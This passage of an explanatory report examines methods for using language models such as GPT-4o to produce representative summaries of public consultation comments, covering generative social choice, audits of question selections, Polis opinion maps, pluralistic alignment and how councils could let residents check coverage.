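Like this method, the simulated election in an AI mediator relies on predicted preferences, but it produces a single compromise. This method can produce statements that contradict one another, which is useful when the council needs to see a disagreement.

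If the drafts and predictions were perfect, the result would always satisfy balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people all rated some possible statement at 5 or more. When the program first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available at the start of that round, so some possible draft had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The program must have chosen a draft that did at least as well, so everyone it set aside in that round rated the draft at 5 or more. At least one of the 20 therefore got a statement they rated at 5 or more, as balanced justified representation requires.

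In a pilot study in August 2024, 100 Americans described their views on abortion. The method produced three statements clearly in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against, and one in between. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

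The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they gave GPT-4o everybody's answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt. The figures were then 78 and three. Matching people to the statements that suit them best also makes both methods look better than they are. For a familiar issue such as abortion, the extra steps seem to have improved the results only slightly.

The more elaborate method still has an advantage that ratings don't capture. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that explicit rules commit a system to a particular account of representation and make the system easier to interpret. A resident could challenge the rule that 20 people deserve a statement, but couldn't easily challenge whatever led a single prompt to produce one summary instead of another.

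The guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions, which were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o also had more information than a council usually would, since participants spent a median of 26 minutes on written answers and rated several example statements.

Boehmer and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary comments and a word limit. In one test, they summarised suggestions from 41 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in at most 164 words. GPT-4o then estimated how each person would rate the statement assigned to them on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.54, compared with 3.06 for a summary produced with a single prompt. However, the researchers used one set of prompts to build the summary and another to score it, and the two sets produced estimates that agreed poorly, so at least one must have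 been unreliable.

The adapted method was also slow. Across four tests with 41 to 80 people each, it took 31 to 65 minutes and used GPT-4o to process roughly 10 to 25 million input tokens (short pieces of text). Newer models should be faster, but the method already wrote worse statements when it handled many people with differing opinions. Nobody has shown that it would work for four thousand residents.

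### Auditing a slate of questions

A council can also check a selection that someone has already made. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, did this for citizens' deliberations on American electoral reform and on AI. Small groups had proposed questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator had chosen which ones to ask. The researchers, who include Ariel Procaccia, a co-author of both versions of generative social choice, gave each selection a score:

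**score = size of the largest overlooked group ÷ (n/k)**

A group counts as overlooked if all its members value the same unasked question more than any of them values anything on the list. With 100 people and five questions, an overlooked group of 30 gives a score of 1.5. A score below 1 means the list satisfies justified representation.

The moderators' lists failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst score was 2.23, which corresponds to an overlooked group of about 60 of the 293 participants, when 27 would have been enough for a claim. GPT-4o's lists scored better on average than the moderators' in 10 sessions, but in three sessions the GPT-4o average was still above 1.

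An optimisation program that chose from participants' own questions passed every time, as did the best of 100 lists from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o list beat the optimised list in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six. The comparison with the moderators is generous to both methods, because the researchers selected these lists using the same score they used to judge them. The moderators were not trying to score well, and they may have had other reasons for their choices, such as avoiding a question that the experts had already answered.

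De and colleagues also had to guess what participants valued. They assumed that people like questions similar to their own, but did not check this with the participants. They measured similarity with embeddings, as the audit of Canada's consultation did. The assumption is more reasonable for questions than for opinions. A supporter and an opponent of the street closure might both want an expert to explain what happened to trade in other towns. But an embedding program could also rate the opinions "trade will suffer" and "trade won't suffer" as similar, although the people who hold them would want very different things from a summary.

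Despite these doubts, the audit is practical. The researchers have built it into an online deliberation platform used in more than 50 countries, so a moderator can compare several lists before choosing one. For a council, generating and auditing many draft summaries seems safer than accepting the first.

### Opinion maps

Polis, an open-source platform, avoids much of the guesswork by having participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, mostly from other participants. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, divides them into groups and shows where the groups agree. Taiwan used it when deciding how to regulate Uber.

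The software and the organisers affect the map, so it isn't a direct picture of public opinion, even though it looks like one. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The software always looks for two to five groups, so it isn't designed to find that a town broadly agrees. About three-quarters of the conversations ended with two reported groups.

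Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped participants using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. He doesn't claim the new numbers are more accurate. But a council that announced "residents fall into two camps" might be reporting a result of how the software works, and could exaggerate the division in the town.

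A minority view can also go largely unseen before many people have voted on it. Polis decides which statement each participant sees next, and its standard formula gives priority to statements that earlier voters agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software bug switched this preference off, apparently without organisers noticing.

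Organisers can also reject statements, and Polis does not notify the participants who wrote them. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Some of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off topic. The typical participant in such a conversation voted on only 15% of the available statements, so even an accepted proposal for a six-month trial might reach few people.

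A council can still use the votes without relying on the map. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared Polis's own summary with two alternatives in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants felt that a method inspired by social choice theory represented their concerns better. Their judgements are more direct evidence than a language model's score, and they suggest that a council could collect votes with Polis but choose the statements with another rule.

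### Can developers train fairer models?

All these methods work around a model's tendencies. Developers could instead train models to handle disagreement better, an aim called pluralistic alignment. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A distributional model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population does.

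The Overton form is closest to what a council needs, although the range of views should come from residents' comments and not from the answers a model rates as reasonable. A steerable model could explain the shopkeepers' case, but fine-tuning models on national survey answers did not make them better at distinguishing groups within a country. The distributional form, which is the goal of preference matching, suits polls better than summaries, because a council that commissions a single report would receive only one of the model's possible answers.

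A model can't learn any of these skills from training data that lack the relevant differences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday chatbot prompts (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The answers reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely, but 21 language models all gave similar answers in English, matching the preferences of only 41% of people.

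A lack of variety in models' answers limits preference training, because models usually write the answers that raters compare. If every answer offers a grieving user secular comfort, raters can't show a preference for a religious one. When researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Training on these more varied sets made models better at learning each of the four kinds of value the researchers tested.

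Meta used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Average agreement improved, and models also learned values that the usual data had hardly covered. But the experiments measured values in a chatbot's answers, not how well a summary covers older people, disabled people or any other group. They therefore don't show whether a model trained on the dataset would mention the pharmacy.

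Even very broad training data won't include a town's views on its own high street. According to *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), most research that applies social choice to AI combines people's preferences before a model's release. The paper instead applies proportional representation when the model answers. This seems to suit consultations better, because the relevant people and their opinions change every time.

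### Letting residents check the summary

The people who wrote a comment are best able to judge whether a summary has covered it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a policy of "trust, but verify", in which participants vote on the AI's statements and on one another's. The organisers adopt the AI's version only if the votes reveal no large group that it has overlooked. Even if the model's predictions were badly wrong, the vote would identify a group of 20 who preferred a statement written by one of them.

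To check a prose summary, the council could send each resident their own comment and the passage meant to cover it, and ask whether the passage includes their point. That would work better than asking whether they like the summary, since people still rated an AI mediator's writing highly when it had left out their opinions.

Many residents won't reply. Only about 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's Polis conversations demonstrably returned for a second session, although the platform's weak login system may have missed some. If the people who return are mostly confident campaigners, the check will repeat the original imbalance, and an organised group could use it to demand more space in the summary. To guard against this, the council could use open objections only to find missing points, and contact a random sample of commenters to estimate how many feel the summary covers their views.

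The sample has to include enough people from small groups. If disabled drivers wrote 5% of four thousand comments, a random sample of 400 would include about 20 disabled drivers. If half of those 20 said that the summary covers their point, the true figure could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. Contacting all 200 disabled drivers would give a more precise estimate.

Someone also has to act on the answers. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends that policymakers disclose how they used a model, look for people it has underrepresented, and make a named person answerable for the work. The principles are sensible, but the paper does not test them. In a consultation, the named official could publish a short response to each objection, either adding the missing point or explaining why it was left out. Noveck would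 also require a clear connection between what people say and what the government decides.

### What it costs to publish coverage by group

A council doesn't need personal details to check whether its summary includes minority views. Justified representation can be tested using only participants' endorsements, and Polis groups people by their votes. "Bridging" algorithms, which choose statements that appeal to opposing camps, did fairly well in Hafid and colleagues' tests, but they require information about each participant's politics, and their results depend on the quality of that information.

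To check whether older or disabled residents fare worse than others, a council has to ask about age and disability, and many people will decline to answer. In Canada's consultation on AI, so few participants gave their age that a table of coverage by age would have left out most of them. People who distrust the government may be the least likely to answer, which would hide the gap the council was looking for.

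The details can also expose people. European data-protection law treats health information and political opinions as especially sensitive, and in a small town a published table may identify someone without naming them. If the table showed that one of the two disabled respondents from a street opposed the closure, neighbours might guess which one. The council could combine districts or leave out groups below a minimum size, but it would then publish nothing about the smallest groups, whose views a summary is most likely to miss. For those groups, it could ask a local disability organisation to compare the draft with the anonymous comments. Nobody would have to disclose a disability to the council, though the result would depend on the judgement of a few readers.
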